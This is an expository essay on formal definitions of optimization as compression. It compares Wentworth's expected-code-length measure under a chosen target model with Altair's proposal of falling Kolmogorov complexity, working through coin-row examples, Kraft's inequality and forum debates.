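# Defining optimization as compression: Shannon code length and Kolmogorov complexity compared

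## Optimization, codes and programs: the ideas needed

In mathematics and engineering, to optimize usually means to search for the input that makes some function as large or as small as possible. In the theory of agents and goal-directed systems, the word has a broader meaning: a process in the world that brings a system into a narrow range of conditions that chance alone would seldom produce. Evolution by natural selection and the work of a crew of builders are both examples. Several writers have tried to define this broader notion exactly enough to calculate with, and one family of their definitions is based on compression. Under these definitions, optimizing a system means making its state describable in fewer bits (binary digits, each a 0 or a 1).

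Information theory offers two ways to count the bits. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, started from a probability distribution and gave short descriptions to the likely outcomes. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, working independently in the 1960s, measured an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The two methods lead to different definitions of optimization, which disagree even on cases as simple as a row of coins. The mathematics behind both is textbook material, but the proposals to define optimization with it are recent and come mostly from posts on LessWrong, an internet forum.

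### From many states to few

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The Ground of Optimization* contains a picture of optimization that later writers adopted. It describes an optimizing system as one that tends to reach a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. For example, the lumber on a building site can start out piled in enormously many ways, but the builders always bring the site to one of the comparatively few configurations that contain a finished house. If somebody moves the lumber ten feet to the left halfway through, the house still goes up. An optimizing system doesn't need a mind, since a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes also fits the description.

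Flint's account distinguishes optimizing systems from other systems, but it does not by itself quantify how much optimization occurred. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to do this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure of the space of outcomes, which can be a plain count if the list is finite. In that case, he divides the number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred by the total number of outcomes, which gives the relative size of the target. The amount of optimization is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction.

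Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the second best occurs. Two of the eight are at least that good, a fraction of 1/4, so the process scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst none, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each further bit halves the target, so hitting a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion target about 40. Yudkowsky chose a logarithm because real achievements are rarer still. For example, someone who shuffled all the letters of a book a trillion times would still have almost no chance of getting a Shakespeare play.

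The 2 bits given by the formula also measure a saving in description length. We can label the eight outcomes from best to worst with three binary digits, 000 to 111. Someone who knows only that one of the eight occurred needs all three digits to learn which. Someone who knows that it was one of the best two needs only the last digit, because the first two must be 00.

We still need a way to choose the ordering, a difficulty Yudkowsky raised himself. If thirty coin flips produce some random-looking pattern, an onlooker needs a reason to doubt that a mind wanted exactly that pattern. Yudkowsky's criterion is total message length. A description of what a mind wants and how capable it is should shorten the description of what happens afterwards by more than its own length. Otherwise, talking about a mind brings no predictive gain. For the thirty flips, spelling out the supposed wish takes about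 as many bits as it saves. This criterion settles what an onlooker should believe, but leaves open how to treat a case in which somebody really did want the pattern.

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) treated Flint's picture and Yudkowsky's count as versions of one idea, optimization as compression, and applied it to the house example. If a probability model makes it very likely that the site contains a house, an efficient code for that model uses short strings for states with a house and longer strings for states without one. Piles of lumber then take more bits to describe than a house does, so the builders shorten the description of the site by building the house. How literally this can be taken depends on the link between a thing's probability and the length of its description.

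### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of binary digits, called a code word, to each object on a list. Morse code keeps messages short by using fewer signals for common letters, with one dot for *e* and four signals for the rare *q*. But the dot for *e* also begins several other letters, so a run of dots and dashes is ambiguous unless operators pause between letters. The same ambiguity arises if A is 0, B is 1 and C is 01, since a receiver who sees 01 cannot tell C from AB.

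A prefix code avoids this because no code word is the beginning of another, so a receiver reading from left to right recognizes the end of each word as soon as it arrives. With A = 0, B = 10, C = 110 and D = 111, the string 0111100 can only split as 0, 111, 10, 0, which is ADBA. Using only prefix codes does not require longer code words, since, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2010) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, every unambiguous code has a prefix code with the same word lengths.

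Short code words are a scarce resource, and L. G. Kraft's inequality measures the scarcity. If the code words of a prefix code have lengths l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on, then

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1,

and conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality there is a prefix code with those lengths. To see why, consider all endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Half of them begin with 0, a quarter with 10, an eighth with 110. A code word of length l takes up a share 2^(−l) of the sequences, namely those that begin with it. Two words of a prefix code can never share a sequence, because then one word would be the beginning of the other. The shares therefore add up to at most the whole. The code for A, B, C and D has shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which use up the budget exactly. The ambiguous code with A = 0, B = 1 and C = 01 would need 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4, which is more than there is.

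So how should one spend the budget? Probabilities also add up to 1, and the best plan is to give each object a share equal to its probability. Setting 2^(−l) = P(x) and solving for l gives the ideal code length of x:

l(x) = −log₂ P(x) = log₂ 1/P(x).

An object with probability 1/2 gets one digit, and one with probability 1/1024 gets ten. No other assignment gives a shorter average length. If a prefix code gives x a codeword of length l(x), then x's share is Q(x) = 2^(−l(x)), and the code's average length exceeds the average ideal length by Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)). Because the logarithm is concave and the Q(x) sum to at most 1, this excess is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same distribution.

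The least average itself is the entropy of the distribution,

H(P) = sum over x of P(x) log₂ 1/P(x).

The code for A, B, C and D is Shannon's example, for a source in which A comes up half the time, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each. To find the code words, Shannon listed the symbols from most to least probable. For each symbol, he added up the probabilities of the symbols above it, wrote the total in binary, and kept as many digits as the ideal code length, rounded up to a whole number.

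| Symbol | Probability | log₂ 1/P | Total probability of the symbols above | Code word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 = 0.000 in binary | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.100 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.110 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 | 7/8 = 0.111 | 111 |

The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 7/4 bits per symbol, which equals the entropy. A code with two digits for every symbol would use 2 bits per symbol, so using the probabilities shortens the average length by an eighth. If the four symbols were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits and no saving would be possible. If A were certain, the entropy would be 0.

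The ideal code lengths in the table are whole numbers because every probability is a power of one half. A symbol with probability 1/3 has an ideal length of about 1.58 digits, but a code word must have a whole number of digits. Rounding up adds less than one digit per symbol, so the best achievable average length always lies between H(P) and H(P) + 1. Encoding a run of N independent symbols together reduces the overhead to less than 1/N of a digit per symbol, because the rounding happens only once per run. Writers therefore usually ignore the rounding and use "code length" to mean −log₂ P(x), even when it is a fraction.

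A probability model determines the ideal code lengths, and code lengths that use up the Kraft budget determine a probability model, Q(x) = 2^(−l(x)), even if no real source follows it. A code made for one distribution can also encode a source that follows another. Suppose the source changes so that A, B, C and D are equally likely, but the code in the table stays in use. The average length is now (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits, worse than the 2 bits of the plain two-digit code. If the source produced only D, the average would be 3 bits, even though the source's entropy would be zero. An average that takes its lengths from one distribution and its frequencies from another is an expected code length, or cross-entropy.

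### Programs as descriptions

Entropy is a property of a source, not of any single message it produces. Shannon remarked that a machine that computes the successive digits of π has zero entropy, because only one message is possible. A machine that always printed the same page of gibberish would also have zero entropy. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a source that can send only two messages, whose entropy is at most 1 bit however long and intricate the messages are. Kolmogorov thought the probabilistic notion was well suited to a stream of congratulatory telegrams, where there are many similar messages to draw statistics from, but doubted that it could measure the information in a novel. He wanted a quantity that applies to the individual object.

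The length of an object's shortest description is an obvious candidate for measuring its complexity, but the descriptions must be in a fixed language. Kolmogorov and the others settled on computer programs. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that carries out one definite procedure on any input. For present purposes, it is much the same as a program in an ordinary programming language. One can list all such machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Some machines are universal. Given a number i and an input y, a universal machine U does whatever Tᵢ would do with y. An everyday computer with an interpreter installed behaves in this way, since the right software makes it imitate any other computer. To measure descriptions, one picks a single universal machine, called the reference machine, and keeps to it. A different choice changes the measured lengths by at most a constant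 that does not depend on the object, because a program for one machine will run on the other once an interpreter of fixed size is placed before it.

*A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (Chaitin, 1975) also requires programs to be self-delimiting. The machine reads its program digit by digit from a tape that moves in one direction, and it must stop on its own, with no marker to show where the program ends. No valid program is therefore the beginning of another. On an ordinary computer, the file system records how long each file is, and the file's length doesn't include the information in that record. A self-delimiting program contains this information, so the program's length includes it. Self-delimiting programs also form a prefix code, so the Kraft inequality holds for them as it does for Shannon's code words, and the two kinds of length are in the same units.

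The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the reference machine output x and halt:

K(x) = the smallest length of p such that U(p) = x.

A short program can produce a string of 1,000 zeros. It amounts to "print n times a 0", followed by the number n. The instruction takes a fixed number of bits, c, that depends on the machine. The number must also be self-delimiting, and in the standard scheme that Grünwald and Vitányi use, writing n takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. For n = 1,000 that is roughly 18 bits, so the complexity of the string is at most about c + 18 bits. For a million zeros, the 18 would rise only to 30.

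Suppose we toss a fair coin 1,000 times and write 0 for heads and 1 for tails. We can always print the result with a program that consists of "print the next n digits", then n, then the digits themselves. Its length is 1,000 + 18 bits plus another fixed constant. (Grünwald and Vitányi state this bound as the length of the string plus a constant, which omits the bits needed for n; self-delimiting programs still need them.) Only a few results have much shorter programs. By the Kraft inequality, at most 2^m strings can have programs of m bits or less, while there are 2^1000 equally likely strings of 1,000 digits. The probability that the tosses produce a string with complexity 980 or below, a saving of at least 20 bits, is therefore at most 2^980/2^1000 = 2^(−20), less than one in a million.

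A string can look random and still have low complexity. The first 1,000 binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a program of fixed size can compute them given the number 1,000, so their complexity is a constant plus about 18 bits, as with the zeros. A string is complex in Kolmogorov's sense if no short program produces it, whether or not anybody has found a pattern in it.

### A row of 1,000 coins

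A row of 1,000 coins, each showing heads or tails, is enough to compare the two ways of counting. We again write 0 for heads and 1 for tails. A state of the system is one complete configuration of the row, so it is a string of 1,000 digits. There are 2^1000 possible states, or about 10^301. Four arrangements matter for the comparison.

- All heads.
- Strictly alternating: heads, tails, heads, tails, to the end of the row.
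- A typical random toss, which is whatever comes up when somebody throws all the coins without caring how they land.
- The arrangement r. Somebody tossed 1,000 coins yesterday, wrote down the result, and now wants the row to match that record coin for coin, perhaps because the record is the key to a lock.

The alternating row has 500 heads, about as many as a typical toss, so you could not tell the two apart by counting heads, but you could at once by looking at the order. The row r looks like any other random toss, even in its order. Only the written record, and the fact that somebody wants the row to match it, set r apart from its neighbors. This is Yudkowsky's question about the thirty flips on a larger scale, except that now somebody wants a particular result.

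Suppose the coins start in a random arrangement and a person turns them over, one at a time, until the row matches r. This is optimization in Flint's sense, just as building the house was, because almost any starting arrangement leads to the same end, and if a stranger flips a few coins along the way, the person flips them back. There are two competing definitions for measuring this optimization.

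In the expected-code definition, which Wentworth proposed in 2021, optimizing a system means lowering the expected code length of its state under a target model. The target model is a probability distribution that someone chooses so that its code gives short code words to the target states. In the state-complexity definition, optimizing a system means lowering the Kolmogorov complexity of its actual state.

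## Optimization as a shorter expected code under a chosen model

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth keeps the code fixed and counts a change to the source as optimization if it shortens the average code word. An engineer would normally change the code to fit the source instead, because a code made for one source wastes digits when used on another.

### The definition and its parts

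Besides the state x, the definition needs two probability models and a symbol θ, which stands for whatever can vary and bears on the state, for instance a choice, the settings of a machine, or the care a worker takes. The outcome model M1(θ) gives the probability of each state for a given θ. The target model M2 supplies the code, in which a state x has length log₂ 1/P(x | M2). The expected code length for θ is then

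L(θ) = sum over x of P(x | M1(θ)) × log₂ 1/P(x | M2).

This is a cross-entropy, with frequencies from M1 and code lengths from M2. An optimizer, in Wentworth's sense, takes a value θ and returns a value θ′ with L(θ′) ≤ L(θ), with equality only if θ already minimizes L.

The rule should work from many different starting values of θ, which matches the wide range of starting points in Flint's picture. It covers a single step, and feeding θ′ back in gives the next one. The system doesn't need a separate part that does the optimizing. The inequality also holds if θ changes with time and L keeps falling, as when a ball settles slowly into a valley and M2 assigns higher probability to low positions. An optimizer doesn't need to contain M1 or M2 either. When a reader, Jeffrey Ladish, treated M2 as an intelligent system's own model of the world, Wentworth replied that M1 belongs to an observer and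 that M2 specifies what the world is being optimized toward.

The definition also allows different models of how a choice relates to its outcome, with the same formula for L. M1(θ) can be an ordinary model conditioned on someone choosing θ, which is how evidential decision theory evaluates choices. It can also be a causal model in which an intervention sets θ, as in causal decision theory.

For the row of 1,000 coins, let M2 treat the coins as independent, each with probability 0.99 of heads. A head then takes log₂ (1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, and a tail takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. The row of all heads takes 14.5 bits, and the alternating row, with 500 of each, takes about 3,329. A typical random toss takes about the same as the alternating row, give or take about 105 bits, because the code length depends only on the number of tails. A code that listed the coins would take 1,000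 bits for every row. The code for M2 takes more than three times that for a typical row, because the short codewords for rows close to all heads use up most of the total that Kraft's inequality allows.

The wanted arrangement r, which matches yesterday's record, also takes about 3,329 bits to encode under this model, because the model is wrong for someone who wants r. We can choose another M2 in which each coin agrees with the record with probability 0.99. Then r takes 14.5 bits, and all heads takes about 3,329. The definition does not favor orderly targets. This removes Yudkowsky's puzzle about a mind that wants a random-looking pattern, since M2 includes the mind's preference from the start.

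Suppose the target is again all heads, and let θ be the probability that a worker leaves each coin showing heads. If the worker tosses the coins, θ = 0.5 and the expected code length is 3,329 bits. A worker who gets each coin right nine times out of ten reduces this to 677 bits, so going from tossing to fairly careful placement is optimization.

### From codes to utilities and back

Decision theorists usually describe goals with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each state. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the option with the highest average u. Wentworth's definition is equivalent to this but uses different notation.

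A target model M2 directly gives a utility function, u(x) = log₂ P(x | M2). The expected code length L(θ) is then the negative of expected utility, so lowering L(θ) raises expected utility.

The opposite direction takes slightly more work, because utilities can be any numbers, while probabilities must be positive and sum to 1. Fortunately, the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying u by a positive number α and adding a constant β never changes which of two options has the higher average, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two cities is warmer. So we can look for α and β such that

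αu(x) + β = log₂ P(x | M2), or equivalently P(x | M2) = 2^β × 2^(αu(x)).

The right-hand side is always positive. For a finite set of states, it sums to 1 if β = −log₂ Z, where Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all states. Any positive α will do, so each utility function has a whole family of target models. The code length of x is log₂ Z − αu(x), and averaging over the outcome model gives

L(θ) = log₂ Z − α × (expected utility under M1(θ)).

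Z does not depend on θ, so whatever minimizes L maximizes expected utility. (Wentworth uses powers of e instead of 2, which only rescales α.)

Suppose a building site can end up with a pile of lumber, a shed or a house, with utilities 0, 1 and 3. With α = 1, the three weights are 1, 2 and 8, which sum to 11, so M2 gives the outcomes probabilities 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11. Their code lengths are 3.46, 2.46 and 0.46 bits. A contractor who is certain to build a shed has an expected code length of 2.46 bits. One who will produce either a house or a pile of lumber, with even odds, has an expected code length of (0.46 + 3.46)/2 = 1.96 bits. The gamble's expected code length is half a bit shorter, and its expected utility is half a unit higher, at 1.5 rather than 1.

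The link between utility and code length is older than the post. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, derived a measure of reward from probabilities. They required it to be a real number, to be higher for more probable events, and to add up, so that the reward for coffee and a croissant is the reward for the coffee plus the reward for the croissant given the coffee. Only a positive constant times the logarithm of the probability meets these conditions. They also showed how to convert rewards back into probabilities, with the same formula for β.

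Ortega and Braun, however, interpret the probabilities in their result as a description of how a system behaves, and they equate its tendencies with its preferences. Wentworth's M2 need not resemble anything the system has ever done. For example, the target for a heap of coins that nobody has touched can be all heads, even though the heap is very badly optimized for that target.

### What the number of bits measures

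The free choice of α changes the number of bits but not which options are better. If the target model gives each coin probability 0.9 of heads instead of 0.99, all heads takes 152 bits to encode and a typical toss takes about 1,737. Turning a typical toss into all heads shortens the code by 1,585 bits under this model and by 3,315 under the first.

Yet the two models represent the same preferences. In both, each additional head shortens the code by a fixed amount, so both correspond to a utility function that counts heads, and they differ only in α.

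| Probability of heads in M2 | α (bits saved per extra head) | All heads | 500 heads | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.00 | 585 | 1,085 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 3.17 | 152 | 1,737 | 1,585 |
| 0.99 | 6.63 | 14.5 | 3,329 | 3,315 |
| 0.999999 | 19.93 | 0.001 | 9,966 | 9,966 |

An agent with any of these four target models would make the same choices, even between gambles, so observing its choices can't reveal which row of the table is right. The saving in the last row is nearly ten times the 1,000 bits needed to write down the entire state.

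Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel conclude in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) that, with α = 1, an action that achieves one more unit of expected utility than another saves exactly one more bit, and doubling the utilities doubles the bits. They accept that the equivalence is as strong as it could be, but say this is why it doesn't give a useful measure of optimization power, since the bits are utility under another name. Wentworth had pointed out that α can be chosen freely, but he did not draw this consequence from it. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) describes the same constant as "a conversion factor between utilities and information", and a number of bits is meaningful only after someone chooses that factor.

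Yudkowsky's count has no such constant. All heads is the single best of 2^1000 rows, so it scores 1,000 bits however strongly anyone prefers heads. But his count requires a baseline, a measure of how likely or how numerous the outcomes would have been without optimization, and the choice of baseline is disputed.

The two measures are easy to confuse, as an exchange under Wentworth's post shows. A commenter, localdeity, imagined a world whose state takes 100 bits to describe. Someone dislikes 2^98 of the 2^100 states, scattered without pattern, and likes all the others equally. Specifying one of the liked states takes 99.58 bits, so giving this person everything they want shortens the description by only 0.42 bits. localdeity thought that a quantity that can be so small when someone's wishes are completely fulfilled is a poor measure of optimization.

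Wentworth called this a feature. Three quarters of all states are acceptable to this person, so they are easy to satisfy and other agents give up little to do so. He added that utility has no natural scale, whereas compression gives a meaningful measure of how large a change is.

That defense works for Yudkowsky's count but not for Wentworth's own formula. The 0.42 bits is log₂(4/3), which measures how much the set of possible states shrinks. In Wentworth's formula, if liked states have utility 1 and disliked states 0, expected utility rises from 3/4 for a random state to 1 for a liked one. The expected code length therefore falls by α/4 bits, which can be any number depending on the choice of α.

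Localdeity's other complaint was that shrinking the set of states has little to do with effort. Typing 100 chosen digits picks one possibility out of 10^100 and takes a minute. Making one's net worth exactly a trillion dollars picks one out of about a trillion, and hardly anyone can do it. Localdeity also described a wall of cubbyholes in ten rows of ten, with ten heavy rocks to put in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column and a third in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable, each person's goal is one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, or 44 bits, but filling the top row takes far more lifting.

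Wentworth answered that the example looks at only part of the world. Lifting matters because energy is limited. A person who uses it on the top row can't also use it to shorten the description of something else, and a full account would include that loss. Localdeity replied with the example of a charged battery. The stored energy has few possible states, but using it turns most of it into waste heat, which has a great many. Using the battery to turn one huge stone die to a chosen face might take as much energy as turning 1,000 small dice, even though turning the huge die fixes only about 2.6 bits and turning the small dice fixes about 2,585.

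I think Localdeity has the stronger argument. Wentworth is right that the calculation can account for energy use, but it does so through M2, if someone includes the energy in the state and gives longer codes to states in which it is gone. The number of bits does not by itself measure effort, and neither does expected utility, to which it is equivalent.

### Predictability and fit

Information theory offers something that the language of utilities does not, which is a standard way to split the objective in two. Adding and subtracting the entropy of the outcome model gives

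L(θ) = H(M1(θ)) + D(M1(θ) ‖ M2),

where D, the KL divergence, is

D(M1(θ) ‖ M2) = sum over x of P(x | M1(θ)) × log₂ [P(x | M1(θ)) / P(x | M2)].

The entropy is the part of the expected length that no code can remove, and the divergence is the extra length from using a code made for M2. So making the state more predictable or bringing its distribution closer to M2 can shorten the expected code.

The order of the two models in D matters, and Wentworth's post mistakenly reverses them, as Leon Lang noted in a review. For tossed coins and the 0.99 model, the correct order gives 2,329 bits and the reverse gives 919. Lang also compared the definition with generative modeling in machine learning, where the data distribution is given and training adjusts the model to match it. In Wentworth's setup, the model is fixed and the optimizer adjusts the world.

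The worker with the coins shows how the two parts move. M2 again gives each coin probability 0.99 of heads.

| Probability θ that each coin ends up heads | Entropy | Divergence from M2 | Expected code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,329 | 3,329 |
| 0.9 | 469 | 208 | 677 |
| 0.99 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

At θ = 0.99 the outcome model and the target model are identical, so the divergence is zero. Raising θ to 1 adds 14.5 bits of divergence but removes 81 bits of entropy, so their sum, the expected code length, is lower. A worker who minimizes expected code length will therefore set every coin to heads, even though a row drawn from M2 would have about ten tails.

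An anonymous commenter on the post pointed out that this happens in general. If θ can produce any distribution, the best one puts all its probability on the state that M2 makes most probable, because L is an average of code lengths and can't be lower than the shortest of them. The entropy then goes to zero and, in the commenter's view, the terms never reach a balance. Wentworth replied that he had not intended a trade-off like the one between bias and variance in statistics, and that the divergence still determines which state the optimizer ends up in.

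*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) compares the two goals. Its "evidence objective" maximizes the expected log-probability of outcomes under a desired distribution, which is Wentworth's objective with the sign reversed. Its "divergence objective" minimizes only D. In a numerical example, the desired distribution had two humps, one centered at 1 and a narrower one at 4. Millidge, Seth and Buckley optimized an adjustable distribution, also with two humps, for each objective in turn. It collapsed to an extremely sharp spike at the highest point of the desired distribution under the evidence objective, but reproduced both humps almost perfectly under the divergence objective.

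The two objectives also predict different behavior. If one option is rewarded 90% of the time and another 10%, a utility maximizer always chooses the first. People in experiments often choose the second about 10% of the time, which is called probability matching, and Millidge and colleagues show that minimizing the divergence produces it. Under the expected-code definition, which is equivalent to expected utility, those choices are failures to optimize fully.

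Wentworth nevertheless wanted to say that an optimizer makes the world look like M2. That description is accurate if the entropy can't change, as in a closed system with reversible dynamics, because then the divergence is the only part of L left to reduce. For other cases, he proposed redescribing the system so that its entropy stays fixed. Suppose a person can settle some number either by flipping a coin, which has 1 bit of entropy, or by rolling a die, which has 2.58. In the new description, the coin flip and the die roll both always happen, both results are part of the state, and the person only decides which one counts. The enlarged state has 3.58 bits of entropy whatever the person decides. We also extend M2 with a uniform distribution over the added results, so that they add the same number of bits to every code word and don't affect the ranking. Edouard Harris wrote out a formal version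 in the comments, and Wentworth confirmed it.

The mathematics is right, but minimizing the divergence in the enlarged system still favors a single state of the original one. With a fair coin and die, the added results contribute 3.58 bits to both the entropy and the expected code length. These contributions cancel, so the divergence in the enlarged system equals the expected code length in the original one. Suppose the person can also ignore the coin and die and set the number by hand to whichever value M2 makes most probable. This option has the lowest expected code length in the original system, so it has the lowest divergence in the enlarged one.

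### The same term in active inference

Wentworth ended his post by guessing that Karl Friston had already said all this. Friston is a neuroscientist known for active inference, a theory in which perception and action both serve to reduce a quantity called free energy. MacDermott checked and reported in a comment that the guess was correct, since one term in Friston's formula for evaluating a plan is Wentworth's expected code length.

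The formula appears in Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, a study of simulated rats in mazes with Friston among its authors. The value of a plan is the sum of two parts:

value = expected ln P(o) + expected information gain.

In the first part, o is what the animal will observe, and P is a distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes it wants, such as finding food in the arm of the maze it enters. Friston calls this part extrinsic value. Apart from the sign and the use of natural logarithms, it is L(θ), with the plan as θ and P as the target model. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014) constructs P from rewards by passing the returns from each outcome through a softmax function, which makes probabilities proportional to exponentials of the returns. The softmax has an adjustable parameter β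 that plays the same role as α.

*Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) makes the coding interpretation explicit. It defines utility as the logarithm of the preference distribution and describes negative expected utility as the average code length when outcomes are encoded with a code made for the preferred ones.

The second part of Friston's formula, which has no counterpart in Wentworth's, rewards a plan for what the agent expects to learn about facts it can't observe directly, such as which arm of the maze holds the food. Pezzulo and colleagues' simulated rats paused to recall earlier trials when they were unsure where the food was, and stopped doing so once they had learned the maze.

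Adding this part can change which outcomes the optimizer aims for. Sweeney and colleagues rearrange the complete formula, written as a cost, into the divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones plus a term for how loosely observations depend on the hidden state. If each hidden state fixes what the agent will observe, the second term is zero and only the divergence remains. Such an agent, with the 0.99 model as its preferences for the coins, would rather have each coin come up heads with probability 0.99 than with certainty. So the match that MacDermott found holds only for extrinsic value, and an agent that follows Friston's whole formula can behave like the divergence minimizers of Millidge and colleagues. The predictions in active inference are also the agent's own, while M1 can belong to an outside observer.

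### Goals without a ceiling

The conversion from utilities to codes assumed a finite set of states. Daniel Kokotajlo asked about goals with no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible or increasing pleasure minus pain. A code length can't go below zero, so for any M2 some state has the shortest code and no state is better, whereas someone who always wants one more paperclip has no best state.

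Rohin Shah replied that a higher ceiling on utility requires a bigger world, which takes more bits to describe before optimization. If only ten paperclips are possible, the unoptimized world might take 100 bits to describe and the optimized one a single bit. If 10^100 are possible, the unoptimized world might take 10^101 bits and the optimized one still a single bit. Optimization can therefore save more bits in the bigger world because the unoptimized description is longer, while the description of the best state stays near zero bits.

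This handles any finite limit. For a goal with no limit, Wentworth proposed using a series of increasing finite limits. Suppose utility is the number of paperclips x, with α = 1, and the world has room for fewer than n paperclips. Then Z is 2^n − 1, and a state with x paperclips has a code length of almost exactly n − x bits. With n = 1,000, ten paperclips take 990 bits and twenty take 980. With n = 1,000,000, they take 999,990 and 999,980. As n grows, every code length goes to infinity, but the difference between ten paperclips and twenty remains 10 bits. Wentworth suggested keeping the differences and ignoring the infinite part that all the code lengths share. In effect, M2 becomes an improper distribution, one whose total is infinite, which statisticians sometimes use. Very negative utilities don't cause this problem, because they only make probabilities small and codes long.

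The problem arises when the total is infinite, which can happen even if utility has an upper bound. Wentworth's example is a person who assigns utility 1 to every possible number of paperclips. There are infinitely many equally good states, and no probability distribution can give them all the same probability. Ortega and Braun overlooked this in their conversion theorem, which covers infinite lists of outcomes but requires only that desirability have an upper bound. The sum in the formula for β must also be finite.

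Wentworth's proposal restores the comparison between options, at least when the averages exist, but it gives up the code. A reader, Sonata Green, showed why it has to with the example of someone who wants as many cubbyholes as possible in a wall for their pigeons. If more holes are always better, each wall must have a longer code than every wall with more holes. But if the blank wall's code has 50 bits, only the lengths from 49 down to 0 are shorter, and they run out after 50 holes. Fractional code lengths don't help. Infinitely many walls would each have a code shorter than 50 bits, so each would add more than 2^(−50) to the Kraft sum, making it infinite when it can be at most 1. For a goal like this, "fewer bits" can only mean fewer than some other state, and the numbers aren't the lengths of any actual code.

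Green's first worry was simpler and also applies to finite walls. A wall with many holes is more complicated than a blank one, and there are more ways to arrange the holes, so improving the wall appears to lengthen its description. Wentworth answered that M2 can give the blank wall an even longer code. Suppose there are 2^20 equally good ways to cut the holes. Each of those walls needs a code of slightly more than 20 bits, and M2 can give the blank wall a 30-bit code. Cutting the holes then saves almost 10 bits, even though there are about a million possible finished walls and only one blank wall.

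The commenter tailcalled raised a similar case about a server. An inefficient program is taking up most of its capacity, and a programmer rewrites it. A wide range of other jobs, presumably useful but unknown in advance, immediately fill the freed capacity. The contents of the machine's memory are now more varied and harder to predict, so the programmer seems to have made the description longer. Tailcalled saw that an M2 with very long codes for the undesirable states would resolve this, as with the wall, but suspected that it might require an improper distribution. Wentworth preferred to change what counts as the state. The programmer is trying to reduce the program's running time, so the running time should take fewer bits to describe, and the contents of memory can be left out.

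Both answers work, but both depend on a choice that isn't part of the definition. Someone has to know that the programmer cares about running time, or that varied and useful work is better than a clogged machine, and build that knowledge into the choice of state or into M2. Without it, we can't use the formula to tell whether the server has become better or worse.

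## Optimization as a fall in the complexity of the state itself

Alex Altair has proposed a definition that doesn't use M2. Altair leads Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and optimizers are. In the comments on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post, he suggested that a system objectively undergoes optimization when the Kolmogorov complexity of its state goes down. He offered this as work in progress and said he hadn't finished the mathematics.

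Altair was answering a complaint about Yudkowsky's measure, which depends on how probable the outcome would have been without optimization. Some readers objected to using an observer's probabilities at all. Someone who completely understands a machine can predict everything it does, so if optimization is a kind of surprise, the machine seems to stop optimizing once someone understands it.

One reply keeps the probabilities but bases them on what would happen without the optimizer. If a room with no tidying robot would be tidy with probability 1/2048, a robot that tidies it gets credit for 11 bits. This credit doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the robot, because the probability is for a room without one. Altair argued that complexity belongs to the state itself, so his proposal needs neither anyone's beliefs nor this comparison. For example, an ice cube is simpler than the same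 amount of liquid water.

### A difference between two states

As a formula, the amount of optimization between two times is

K(x before) − K(x after).

A positive number means optimization, and a negative number means the state has become more complex. The formula contains no utility function or probability distribution, but whoever applies it still has to decide what the system includes, how to write its states as strings, and which reference machine to use.

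Altair left out the utility function because he thinks that utilities matter only for agents. Suppose five states rank from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent may have to choose between a 70% chance of D, with B otherwise, and a 60% chance of E, with A otherwise. The ranking isn't enough to decide, because the answer depends on how much better E is than D. A ball rolling into a crater, which Altair counts as an optimizing system, never faces such a choice. He also works with deterministic systems that follow a single path, so he has no distribution of outcomes to average over.

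The formula has no adjustable scale like α either. The complexity of a row of 1,000 coins is at most about 1,000 bits plus some overhead, so it can't fall by more than that, however strongly anyone cares about the result.

Altair's earlier measure, in his *draft introduction to optimization*, requires more input from the user: an ordering of the states and a probability for each. It scores each state by Yudkowsky's count, but uses probabilities instead of numbers of outcomes. The optimization between two states is the difference between their scores, so, as in the new measure, only the endpoints matter and reversing a change reverses the sign.

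If outcomes of tossing 1,000 fair coins are ranked by the number of heads, a row of all heads again scores 1,000 bits. The alternating row has 500 heads, and a random toss does at least that well with probability 0.51, so the alternating row scores about 1 bit. Under the state-complexity definition, the two rows score almost the same, because a short program can print either one.

The earlier draft treats the ordering as an input, since one can imagine a process that aims at any ordering. But Altair added that in nearly every practical case the system is more or less objectively moving up a particular ordering, and he promised to explain how to find it. He introduced Kolmogorov complexity to do this.

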